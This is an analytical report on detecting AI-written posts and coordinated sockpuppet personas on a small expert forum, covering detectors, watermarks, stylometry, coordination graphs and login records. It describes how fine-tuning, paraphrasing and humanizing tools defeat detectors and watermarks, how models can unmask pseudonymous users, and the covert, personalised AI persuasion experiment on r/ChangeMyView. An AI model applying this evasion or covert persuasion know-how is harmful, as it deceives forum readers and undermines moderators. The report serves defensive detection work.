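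Fine-tuning the model causes larger drops in detection accuracy. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets and had it write tweets on political subjects. On equal numbers of human and AI tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% with the ordinary model to 49.4% with the fine-tuned one, which is no better than chance. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's own output reached only 72%. Fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model. The study tested 2024 models and a 2025 detector, so newer ones may give different results, but detector makers will still not have seen an operator's private model.

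Detectors can also learn to rely mostly on surface features of a post rather than on signs of machine authorship. Zhou and Zhan improved a detector to an AUC of 0.82 by calibrating it on disaster posts. They then found that seven surface features, such as hashtags, links, punctuation and length, were enough to score 0.78 on a similar comparison. After they evened out the differences in those features, the calibrated detector's score on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

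Formatting can cause false alarms as well. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation ran new Wikipedia editors' work through the detector Pangram in the second half of 2025. Pangram worked well on plain prose but wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines full of lists and fragments, so staff began removing everything except prose before running it. Posts on a technical forum are full of code, logs and bullet points, so a moderator would have to do the same, which would often leave very little text to test.

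Sources disagree most about edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 study of academic abstracts, a model lightly refined human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions and GPTZero 38%. Wiki Education, however, found that the smallest corrections with the writing assistant Grammarly never set off Pangram, though Grammarly's more advanced features did. The most likely explanation is that "light" editing covers everything from fixing commas to rephrasing every sentence. In the abstracts study, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-written versions after software meant to make AI text seem human had reworked them.

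### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds while the model is writing. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" at every step, and the model chooses green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can look for it by counting the green tokens.

Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and the watermark raises the share to 65%. An unmarked post of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A marked post of that length would have about 130, which is more than four standard deviations higher and would almost never happen by chance. In a post of 30 tokens, the expected number is 15 without the watermark and 19 or 20 with it. The standard deviation is 2.7, so the marked post is only about 1.6 standard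 deviations higher, and on a busy forum many unmarked posts would score as high.

Technical text is harder to watermark because the model can favour green words only where several words would do, and often only one command or function name is correct. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, a 2026 paper, describes the same difficulty in translation, where the source text largely fixes the wording.

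Rewording also removes much of the signal. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested SynthID, Google's watermark. The detector found the mark in only 59 of the marked texts (20%), and after paraphrasing it detected the mark in only one of those 59. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. A newer method for a class of open models, from *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), held up better. After paraphrasing, it still caught 35% of texts from one model and 57% from another, with a false positive rate of at most 1.1%.

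A watermark in a forum post would be fairly good evidence that a particular provider's model wrote it. Moderators can conclude nothing from the absence of a watermark, because providers don't have to add one and an operator can privately run an open model without one.

### Human readers

Ordinary readers are bad at telling AI writing from human writing. Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people whether tweets were human or AI. Participants were right 61% of the time when the AI tweets came from standard GPT-4o and 54% when they came from the tuned version.

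Experience using language models for writing seems to help people recognize their output. In 2025, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people who often used the models this way to judge whether each of 300 articles was machine-written, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. Many members of a technical forum probably have similar experience, but a forum comment gives them far less evidence than an article, and most forums can't spare five attentive judges for a suspicious post.

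Wiki Education's staff, who were also experienced, noticed typical signs such as bold type and bulleted lists in odd places, but concluded that judging by tone alone was not enough. They learned more from checking the content. Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, none from before ChatGPT's release. When staff looked up the cited sources, they found that more than two thirds of the flagged articles contained claims the sources did not support. An expert community is well equipped for this kind of checking. It exposes careless use of AI, but a persona whose technical statements are all correct would pass.

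### What a flag is worth on a forum of 500

Suppose 5 of a forum's 500 accounts are false, and a moderator has a test that catches 90% of false accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On average the test flags 4.5 of the 5 false accounts and 4.95 of the 495 genuine ones. Its precision is 4.5 / (4.5 + 4.95), or about 48%, so a flagged member is slightly more likely to be innocent than not. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

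| False positive rate | Genuine accounts flagged, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 99% |
| 1% | 4.95 | 48% |
| 3% | 14.85 | 23% |
| 10% | 49.5 | 8% |

Pangram wrongly flagged none of nearly ten thousand human texts, which appears to put the best detectors in the top row. But those texts were mostly long documents, and the false positive rate could be much higher for short posts full of code.

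Small tests can also make a rate look better established than it is. Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 495 human passages. The passages came from only 99 authors, five each, and Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent. If they were, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. In the worst case, where a detector gets either all or none of an author's passages wrong, there are only 99 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

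A forum with an old archive can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on posts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with university application essays. GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave the old essays a clear "AI" verdict. Counting "mixed" verdicts too made Pangram's false positive rate much higher, while GPTZero's rose sharply only if less confident verdicts were also counted. A moderator who treats "mixed" as proof of guilt may therefore be using a considerably worse test than the one advertised.

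### Adding up evidence from many posts

An account usually has more than one post, and the evidence from several can be combined. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is if the account is false, divided by how probable it is if the account is genuine. Suppose the test above applies to single posts. A flag then has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and an unflagged post has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. If the results are independent, their logarithms add:

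log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + Σ log(likelihood ratio of post i)

The base-10 logarithm of the starting odds, 5 to 495, is −2.00. Each flag adds 1.95 and each unflagged post subtracts 1.00. One flag brings the total to about −0.04, which corresponds to the 48% probability from before. A second flag brings it to 1.91, or odds of about 82 to 1, and raises the probability that the account is false to 99%. If the second post is unflagged instead, the probability drops to about 8%.

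Pooling helps in practice. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a classifier on AI posts that imitated real users, then tested it on fox8. Its AUC was 0.72 on single posts and about 0.97 when they averaged its scores over 20 posts per account. The fox8 accounts were crude by today's standards, and the researchers warn that their detectors may struggle with more advanced bots. They also say that nobody should use the models to ban accounts automatically.

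Adding the logarithms fails when a detector repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same person. Suppose the 1% of false alarms all come from a few members whose natural style resembles a model's, and the test flags everything they write. Every genuine member flagged once is then flagged again, so 4.95 genuine accounts still get two flags. Of the 5 false accounts, 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 get two, so the precision is 4.05 / 9, or 45%. The second flag adds no evidence against the member, but the moderator who added the logarithms believes the case is 99% certain.

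Real errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A moderator could estimate them better by using the old archive again, this time to measure how often the detector flags several posts by the same genuine member. This can't clear a newcomer, who has no old posts, and newcomers are the people moderators will most often want to check.

### Honest members use AI too

On some forums, genuine members use AI to write or translate, like the German historian that a moderator of r/AskHistorians imagined. A detector can therefore correctly flag an account for AI text even though the account is genuine, which the calculations so far have not allowed for. Suppose that 50 of the 495 genuine members regularly polish their posts with a chatbot, and that a detector recognises AI text perfectly. It flags 55 accounts, those 50 and the 5 false ones, so its precision as a test for false personas is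 9%. Better recognition of AI text would not raise that figure.

Translation is a separate difficulty. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's own documentation puts AI translations outside the tool's scope.

Desai and colleagues offer a possible way round this by asking models separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly recognised human ideas in 99% of the texts where a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the prose. If that held for forum posts, it could protect the historian who uses a translator. It would do less against the contractor on the database forum, who decides what each persona will praise and complain about and has the model write the posts, because those posts also contain human ideas in AI prose.

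#### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, probably because the essays were predictable. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which lowers the perplexity of their text.

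That figure should not be applied to the best current detectors. Desai and colleagues tested human texts that included student essays, peer reviews and academic writing. They do not give a separate rate for non-native writers, but with at most one false flag in 9,687 texts, no large group of writers can have been flagged often. If only 500 of the texts were by non-native speakers, the highest possible rate among them would be 0.2%. Clumsy English may now even make a text more likely to be judged human. In one example, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged a story's prose to be human partly because of the ungrammatical phrase "mistook greatness with size".

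But writers who worry that their English is clumsy have a good reason to ask a chatbot to correct it, and the study of academic abstracts suggests that a detector may then flag the result. Dawkins and colleagues point out that such help lets people who are not proficient in a language write clearly. The danger for these members has probably shifted from detectors wrongly flagging their own writing to moderators treating a correct flag as evidence of fraud. A forum that still uses an old or free detector may have both problems.

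### One operator or one model?

Stylometry compares writing habits to judge whether texts share an author. A program turns each account's posts into a list of numbers, such as how often the writer uses "the", "however", a semicolon or a particular sequence of letters. It then measures how similar two lists are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists have identical proportions. Investigators have long used the method against sockpuppets. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) describes its use on Wikipedia, where one person may write for several accounts and bring the same habits to each.

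When a language model writes for the accounts, their writing habits come largely from the model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) had five open models play 43 personas on a simulated social network, producing 145,090 posts and comments. From the words alone, a classifier could identify the model 92% of the time (chance is 20%) and the persona 33% of the time (chance is 2.3%), so the personas also affected the writing. Roytburg and Ippolito also compared the average style of each combination of model and persona. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model playing a different persona.

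Some of that trace may be subject matter, because a persona interested in economics uses economic terms. *Back in Style* (2026) measured style more directly and found that simple personas played by one model could be told apart only at about chance level. Detailed instructions about how each persona writes made them somewhat easier to tell apart, raising the AUC for GPT-4o mini from 0.48 to 0.59. The "tech-savvy expert", the persona most relevant here, stayed at chance with every model.

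At first this looks like good news for moderators, since six personas that sound alike should be easy to group. The trouble is that an honest member who uses the same model will sound like them too. The relevant likelihood ratio is

P(this much similarity | one operator) / P(this much similarity | different operators)

Suppose 90% of pairs of accounts with a shared operator are as similar as the two under suspicion. If only 1% of unrelated pairs are that similar, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the match is strong evidence of a shared operator. But if both accounts clearly use Claude, the moderator has to compare them with unrelated pairs of Claude users. If 80% of those pairs are equally similar, the ratio is about 1.1 and the match is almost no evidence. These percentages are invented, but the choice of comparison group matters in the same way with real ones.

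Stylometry can therefore link personas only through features that are not common to all the model's users. The operator may leave their own habits in the text when editing drafts by hand, or may have written instructions that make every persona use the same unusual phrase. An uncommon model would also stand out on a forum where nobody else uses it. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, found that individual agents were easier to tell apart than Reddit users. Those agents had different owners, models and instructions, and a few very active ones with peculiar styles accounted for much of the effect, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the simulations.

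Identifying the model more exactly helps only a little. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It did much worse with other companies' models and attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. Even a correct answer only shows that the suspect uses a very popular product. Moderators would need other evidence, such as the timing of the accounts' activity, to link the personas.

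#### Recognising a known writer

The method is stronger when an account pretends to be a particular person, as the AI agent that copied an activist's style on Telegram did. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, a 2026 study of forensic methods, found that no prompting strategy consistently got a model's imitations past programs that check whether two texts share an author. A test by Desai and colleagues was more worrying. They gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit user's name and a subreddit, asked it to imitate that user, and then asked it who had written the results. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and could already recognise from real comments, it named the target from at least one of two imitations. The method also needs past writing to compare against, which a newly invented persona doesn't have. *Stylometric Defenses Against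 Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that accounts without an established record get weaker protection.

Frontier models can also recognise people who write their own posts. Given a single new comment and no other help, Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit username for 79% of comments in r/cpp, a subreddit about the C++ programming language, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, compared with 31% across all the subreddits tested. It did best with very active users and named the right username for only 2% of comments by people with no other recent activity in the subreddit. So it might expose a well-known regular who praises their own project from a second account, but probably not an outside contractor. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10% when another model reworded the comments.

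Using a model this way would put honest members at risk, because many people on technical forums have good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as an employer who reads the forum. A moderator who ran every new account's posts through Fable 5.2 would identify some people who had done nothing wrong. When the model was at least 25% confident, its answers were right 87% of the time, so about one in eight of those answers would name the wrong person.

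## Can shared behaviour reveal the network?

Personas run by one operator tend to share habits as well as a writing style. They may appear in the same threads, recommend the same product or post on the same schedule, and an investigator can look for these habits without knowing who or what wrote the text. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2024) report that text classifiers failed to distinguish the fox8 network's 1,140 accounts from human ones, but that the accounts could be detected by their coordination patterns.

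None of the tests below took place on a small expert forum. Most used data from Twitter, Telegram or news subreddits, where accounts can write far more posts than six personas would need to write on a database forum.

### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) set out what has become the standard method. Behaviour that is unremarkable in one account can be suspicious when several accounts share it. One person may change their username for many reasons, but several accounts that take turns using the same usernames are probably not doing it by chance. The method produces a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain.

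The investigator first picks a kind of action that unconnected people would seldom have in common, such as linking to the same obscure page, and lists every such action by each account. Accounts with too few actions drop out. Rare actions then get more weight than common ones, usually with a formula like this:

w(a, x) = n(a, x) × log(N / d(x))

Here n(a, x) is how many times account a did x, N is the number of accounts, and d(x) is how many of them did x at least once. If everybody did x, the logarithm is zero and x counts for nothing. The similarity of accounts a and b is then the cosine of the angle between their two lists of weights, as in stylometry:

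sim(a, b) = Σ w(a, x) w(b, x) / (√Σ w(a, x)² × √Σ w(b, x)²)

It ranges from 0, for accounts with no actions in common, to 1.

Suppose that on the database forum, 250 of the 500 accounts have linked to the product's manual, 50 to a release announcement and 5 to a little-known benchmark page. With base-10 logarithms, a link to the manual has a weight of 0.30, a link to the announcement 1.00 and a link to the benchmark 2.00. Ana has linked to the manual and the benchmark, Ben to all three pages, and Carla to the manual and the announcement.

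| Pair | Pages in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Manual, benchmark | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Ben and Carla | Manual, announcement | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Ana and Carla | Manual | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Without weights, Ben looks as close to Carla as to Ana. The weights separate the two pairs because hardly anybody else had linked to the benchmark that Ana and Ben shared. But Ana and Ben's score of 0.90 comes almost entirely from that one page, and sharing a single page could easily be a coincidence. Investigators therefore set a minimum level of activity. Pacheco and colleagues required five posts with images, eight posts or ten retweets, depending on the case.

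The investigator then keeps only the strongest links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% in their studies of retweets and of posting times. A percentage cut-off always leaves some links, even on a forum with no false accounts. If every pair among 500 accounts had some similarity, the top 0.5% would be more than 600 links. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, which is to repeatedly shuffle the record of who did what and see how often chance alone produces a link as strong as the one observed.

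Finally, the investigator groups the linked accounts into clusters and reads their posts. This step is essential because the method also finds harmless coordination. In tweets from one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster contained 404 accounts that had posted the same sequences of hashtags. The tweets came through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president about gun deaths on behalf of its users. Those users were coordinated, but they were not necessarily sockpuppets.

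The method also catches accounts that a search for bots would miss. Pacheco and colleagues ran bot-detection software on the accounts from three of their cases, and in two of those cases most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

### Timing, replies and changes of habit

Investigators can build the same kind of graph from many sorts of behaviour. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes software that links accounts that post identical or similar text, share the same web address, or reply to the same post. Replies are probably the most useful of these on a forum, since sockpuppets have to post in the same thread to support one another. *An Army of Me* found that two sockpuppets with the same owner were more likely than two ordinary users to interact in the same discussion at the same time.

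A match also means more if it happens quickly. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, give each pair of accounts u and v a weight that depends on both time and popularity:

w(u, v) = Σ over items k, Σ over time gaps Δt, of e^(−βΔt) / (n(k) − 1)

An item might be a link or a hashtag, and n(k) is the number of accounts that shared it. Each Δt is the time between one account's action and the other's next matching action, and β sets how fast a match loses value as that time grows. Suppose a match loses half its value every hour. If two accounts post a link an hour apart and nobody else posts it, the match adds 0.5 to their weight. If 49 other accounts also post the link, the match adds 0.5 / 50, or 0.01.

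Iannucci and colleagues build a separate network for each type of action (retweets, hashtags, mentions and links) and search for groups of accounts that are connected across these networks. They compared this with other methods on 26 datasets of known operations. On a precision measure of their own design, which favours large and correctly identified groups, the combined method had the best average rank of the 20 methods and a simple count of shared retweets had the worst. Averaged over all six measures, however, a method that used only synchronised mentions did slightly better. Combining signals is useful mainly because the investigator doesn't have to guess in advance which one an operator will leave behind.

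Another signal is how an account's behaviour changes over time. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each account's history into two strings of symbols, one for its posts, replies, reposts and pauses, and one for what the posts contained, such as text, links or pictures. In their best version for finding coordinated accounts, they split the strings into sessions of activity, measured how much each session differed from the one before, and trained a classifier on the pattern of differences.

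F1 combines precision with the share of false accounts caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over 32 operations on Twitter, the classifier had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a method that used timing, 0.56 for one that used hashtags and 0.53 for one that used shared retweets. On fox8, the classifier scored 0.94, but the timing and shared-retweet methods both scored 0.99.

Detection would be harder on a forum than in these tests, where half the accounts in each dataset were false and the classifier had been trained on other, correctly labelled accounts from the same operation. A moderator who faces a new ring has no such examples. The classifier also doesn't use topics, which Ariyarathne and colleagues leave for future work. It might detect that the UI Bakery accounts on Reddit had switched from pictures to text, but not that their subject had changed from cats to business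 software.

### How Alethea linked reworded posts

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. A language model reworded each message, so the posts rarely matched word for word. Alethea, which sells software for detecting influence campaigns, admits that this made the wider network harder for its own software to detect.

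The accounts still had plenty in common. Most had joined X in batches, on dates that matched no big news event, and a few shared a profile picture. They posted only replies to accounts outside the network, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Nearly all the activity was on weekdays, mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time. The rewording was shallow in places, and many accounts called the press secretary "honest" and "transparent". The whole network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, so no account had to be very active.

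The accounts did not always agree. In the first months of 2025, they both praised and criticised the television presenter Rachel Maddow. In July the Justice Department said that it would not release a "client list" belonging to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and within one cluster of about 140 accounts, some defended the decision while others attacked it. An investigator who grouped accounts by opinion would have separated them, even though their creation dates and posting habits linked them. Grouping by opinion could also separate the six personas on the database forum, where one complains about the documentation and another has no complaints.

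Alethea could not identify the operator, and its report does not estimate how many ordinary accounts would show the same traits. X's suspension of at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation offers some independent support. Each sign would be weaker evidence on an expert forum, because many genuine engineers post from work and a dozen might register on the day of a training course. An operator with six personas also has much less need to create accounts in bulk than one with 400.

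### Tests on simulated networks

No full list of false accounts exists for any real platform, so researchers have built artificial networks in which they know every false account.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI agents would coordinate without a human directing them. The researchers, several of them at the University of Southern California, put 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the candidate's side and half opposed. All 50 agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

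The ten campaigners worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each condition ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
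|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |

Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that had a shared plan. Orlando and colleagues conclude that awareness of allies is enough for coordination. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate, which weakens this conclusion.

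The study did not test a detector. The gap between 0.9 and 0.6 suggests that one would do well, but the gap is partly due to the choice of comparison group. The ten campaigners all supported one candidate and had nearly the same prompt, while the ordinary agents had varied backgrounds and opposing politics. A fairer test would compare the campaigners with unconnected supporters of the same candidate. Similarly, the six personas on the database forum should be compared with real fans of the same database.

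Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eleven detectors in *BotSim*. They collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users of six news subreddits and added 1,000 bots, which GPT-4o mini ran to spread disinformation. The bots imitated the real users' activity levels and chose what to reply to. One detector that relied on the text was right 51% of the time, worse than calling every account human (66%). The best detector that used only account statistics reached 78%. The best overall reached 90% by analysing who replied to whom.

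The detectors that analysed replies had an artificial advantage. Qiao and colleagues had collected the human activity beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but no human ever replied to a bot. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, the two best detectors at first became less accurate. On an expert forum, people will answer a persona that asks a reasonable question, so detectors won't be able to rely on a lack of human replies.

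The detectors were also trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, so they could learn the peculiarities of that simulation. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) uses a stricter design, training detectors on an older Twitter dataset and then testing them on four simulated networks, including the one from BotSim.

#### Invented campaigns among real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis got closer to real conditions by adding invented campaigns to real Telegram data from up to 195 channels. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 false channels, and each of these published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that carried the campaign's message. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling false channels from genuine ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

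| What the detector compared | Campaigns that suited it | Campaigns that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

A fifth detector, which looked for shared links, was perfect when the campaign's posts carried the same link and useless otherwise.

To compare meaning, a program turns each post into a list of numbers, so that a sentence and its paraphrase or Russian translation get similar lists. The detector then linked channels that had posted similar messages within six hours of each other. It found every campaign whose channels posted the message four times a day, however they worded it.

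Campaigns that posted the message once a day were much harder to find, despite AUCs of 0.87 and 0.94. On average, one or none of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the false channels in the hardest case, it would have had to flag 17% of the genuine ones. It would have wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence but none of the eight Israeli channels. Aggregators look coordinated because they relay the same reports.

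A persona that posts twice a week posts less often than any account in this experiment. A forum could partly make up for that by examining six months of posts instead of two weeks, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a fully simulated Telegram, where language models played the genuine channels too. Every detector failed there, and comparing meaning did little better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.6. The simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign did not stand out. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that agents in other simulations also often drift towards agreement, while people on real platforms keep arguing. A detector's score in a simulated community may therefore not predict its score in a real one well. Genuine members of real forums might also come to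 resemble one another if they all polish their posts with a chatbot, which could make a campaign harder to detect.

Some of the simulated genuine channels repeated the campaign's message in their own posts, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. On the database forum, the same could happen to an engineer who believes the six personas, tries the product, likes it and says so. As the campaign persuades more people, more honest users will look like members of it.

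### How many false links would a small forum get?

A forum with N accounts has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of accounts, so 500 accounts make 124,750 pairs. If one operator runs five of the accounts and the rest are independent, only 10 pairs share an operator. A test that wrongly links 0.1% of the other pairs would produce about 125 false links. Even if it also found all 10 true links, only about 7% of its links would be correct.

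In theory, looking for clusters works much better than looking for single links. If false links fall at random, the chance that the test wrongly links all three pairs in a given trio of accounts is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A forum of 500 accounts has about 20.7 million possible trios, so the expected number of false triangles is about 0.02. A fully linked ring of five accounts contains ten triangles, so a moderator who ignored isolated links and looked only for triangles would find the ring almost immediately.

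Clustering removes coincidental links between strangers, but it keeps false links that have a common cause. For example, five colleagues who work on the same system and joined the forum after the same conference could produce the same ten links as five personas.

A moderator can also reduce the number of pairs to compare by checking fewer accounts. If only 30 accounts posted this month, including the five in the ring, there are 435 pairs, and a 0.1% error rate gives less than one false link on average. But the error rate may rise, because people who post in the same month about the same product have more in common than two random members do. At a 10% error rate, the 30 accounts would produce about 43 false links.

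Small forums have an advantage over large platforms because they have fewer pairs of accounts to compare. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, and falsely linking the same 0.1% of them would produce 500 million false links. But small forums lack data. A persona that posts twice a week needs four weeks to reach the eight posts that Pacheco and colleagues required in their study of timing. Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the strangers who pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils to share control, sent seven emails between them, so neither would have qualified.

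### Why genuine experts look coordinated

Members of an expert community read the same release notes, link to the same manual and use the same vocabulary. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates a technology forum, gives the example of a thread about operating-system updates where "kernel", "distro", "drivers" and "telemetry" are ordinary words. A program that measured rarity against general English might flag two people as suspiciously similar because both write "telemetry". Calculating the weights from the forum's own posts avoids this mistake, because d(x) is large for a word that everybody there uses.

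The weights can also make specialists look coordinated. Suppose eight members of the database forum use an unusual storage engine. They will link to the same obscure bug reports, reply in the same neglected threads and share terms that nobody else uses. Since the formula gives rare actions the most weight, these eight may be the most tightly connected cluster on the forum, even if they have never exchanged a private message.

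Events can also make unrelated accounts look coordinated. After a major outage, dozens of engineers may post the same status page within an hour. The formula from Iannucci and colleagues gives less weight to links that many accounts share, so it works fairly well for a big outage, but it works badly when a small outage affects only three members, who then post the same rare link within minutes of one another.

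Coworkers are probably the hardest case. They keep the same office hours, use the same products and may join a forum together because their manager recommended it. If they work for a database vendor and praise its product without disclosing their employer, they are misleading readers, even though each account belongs to a real person. If they work for a satisfied customer, they may be doing nothing wrong. A graph of shared behaviour could look the same for either group and for a network of five personas. Pacheco and colleagues point out that their method does not show whether coordinated accounts are authentic or what their operators intend.

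### Login records

Whoever runs a website can usually see evidence that never appears on the page, including browser details, the times at which each account was active, and the IP address behind each login, which identifies the internet connection. The administrator of an independent forum has these records, but on Reddit the company has them and the volunteers who moderate subreddits do not.

Researchers have used such records to study sockpuppets. According to a student's summary of *An Army of Me* by Rama Subramanian, in *Reflection #4*, the study covered nine discussion communities and identified sockpuppets partly by finding accounts that posted from the same IP address in the same discussion. Sockpuppets started fewer discussions than ordinary users, wrote shorter posts and used words such as "I" more often. The people they interacted with also interacted more with one another.

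A study that finds sockpuppets through shared IP addresses will miss owners who used a different connection for each account, so its results describe the less careful owners. Language models have probably made some of the findings about writing style obsolete, because a model can write at any length and use "I" as often as instructed. The finding that sockpuppets cluster together should last longer, because accounts that exist to support one another still have to interact, or at least appear in the same threads.

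Wikipedia combines public and private evidence. An editor who suspects sockpuppetry first points to behaviour that anyone can look up, such as two accounts that keep making the same change to an article. A small group of trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can then examine the accounts' IP addresses and browser details. Wikipedia's rules allow this only with good reason. Starting with public behaviour protects editors' privacy and reduces errors, because a match between two accounts that already behave alike is much stronger evidence than a match found by comparing every account with every other.

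Even then, a shared address does not prove that the accounts have the same owner. Offices, universities and some mobile networks put many people behind one address, so the five colleagues on the database forum would match here too. Different addresses are even weaker evidence of separate owners, since one person can easily use several connections.

### Reading whole histories

A moderator could also give a language model the complete posting histories of two accounts and ask whether one person runs both. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 often identified active Reddit users from a single comment. With whole histories, a model could compare facts as well as style. It might find that two supposed strangers describe the same database migration with the same odd mistake, or that someone who claimed in March to manage a bank's servers claimed in June never to have worked in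 finance.

This would be affordable on a small forum. If each history is 5,000 tokens long, comparing all 124,750 pairs means reading about 1.25 billion tokens. At the prices used for the 18,000-comment campaign, the input would cost about $125 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $10,000 with Fable 5.2. Comparing only the 30 accounts that posted this month would cost about $35 with Fable 5.2.

The accuracy of this method is harder to predict than its cost. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise real people, whose lives and habits show in their writing. An invented persona's life exists only in the operator's file, and a well-kept file may contain no contradictions. Like any other test, a model that compared every pair would produce 125 false links for every 0.1% of error. Its explanations could also sound more certain than the evidence allowed, as ChatGPT's verdict on the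 UI Bakery posts did.

People can do some of this work by hand. Six personas that each post twice a week produce 312 posts in half a year, which a moderator could read in an afternoon. An expert reader may notice that one account never describes a problem that real users of the product complain about every week, or stops replying whenever it is asked for details.

Members may also know one another outside the forum. If two of the five suspects have spoken at conferences and a third used to work with a regular, the cluster is probably a group of colleagues. If nobody has met any of them, that is only slightly more reason for suspicion, because many genuine newcomers and remote workers haven't met other members either. On forums like those Hwang and Foote studied, most members remain strangers, so there may be nobody to ask.

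## Do AI-written arguments change minds?

In long text conversations that people have agreed to, language models now change more minds than champion debaters do. But personas on a forum mostly leave short comments in other people's threads, for readers who never agreed to be persuaded. There is less evidence about such comments, and some of the most relevant comes from an experiment whose subjects did not know they were taking part.

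### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly answered these posts with comments written by language models. They never gave their names and later decided not to publish, but a copy of their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is still online.

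The researchers had a model discard posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed minds in the subreddit.

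For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a judge model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers measured success in deltas (∆), the marks that original posters give to comments that made them reconsider or modify their views.

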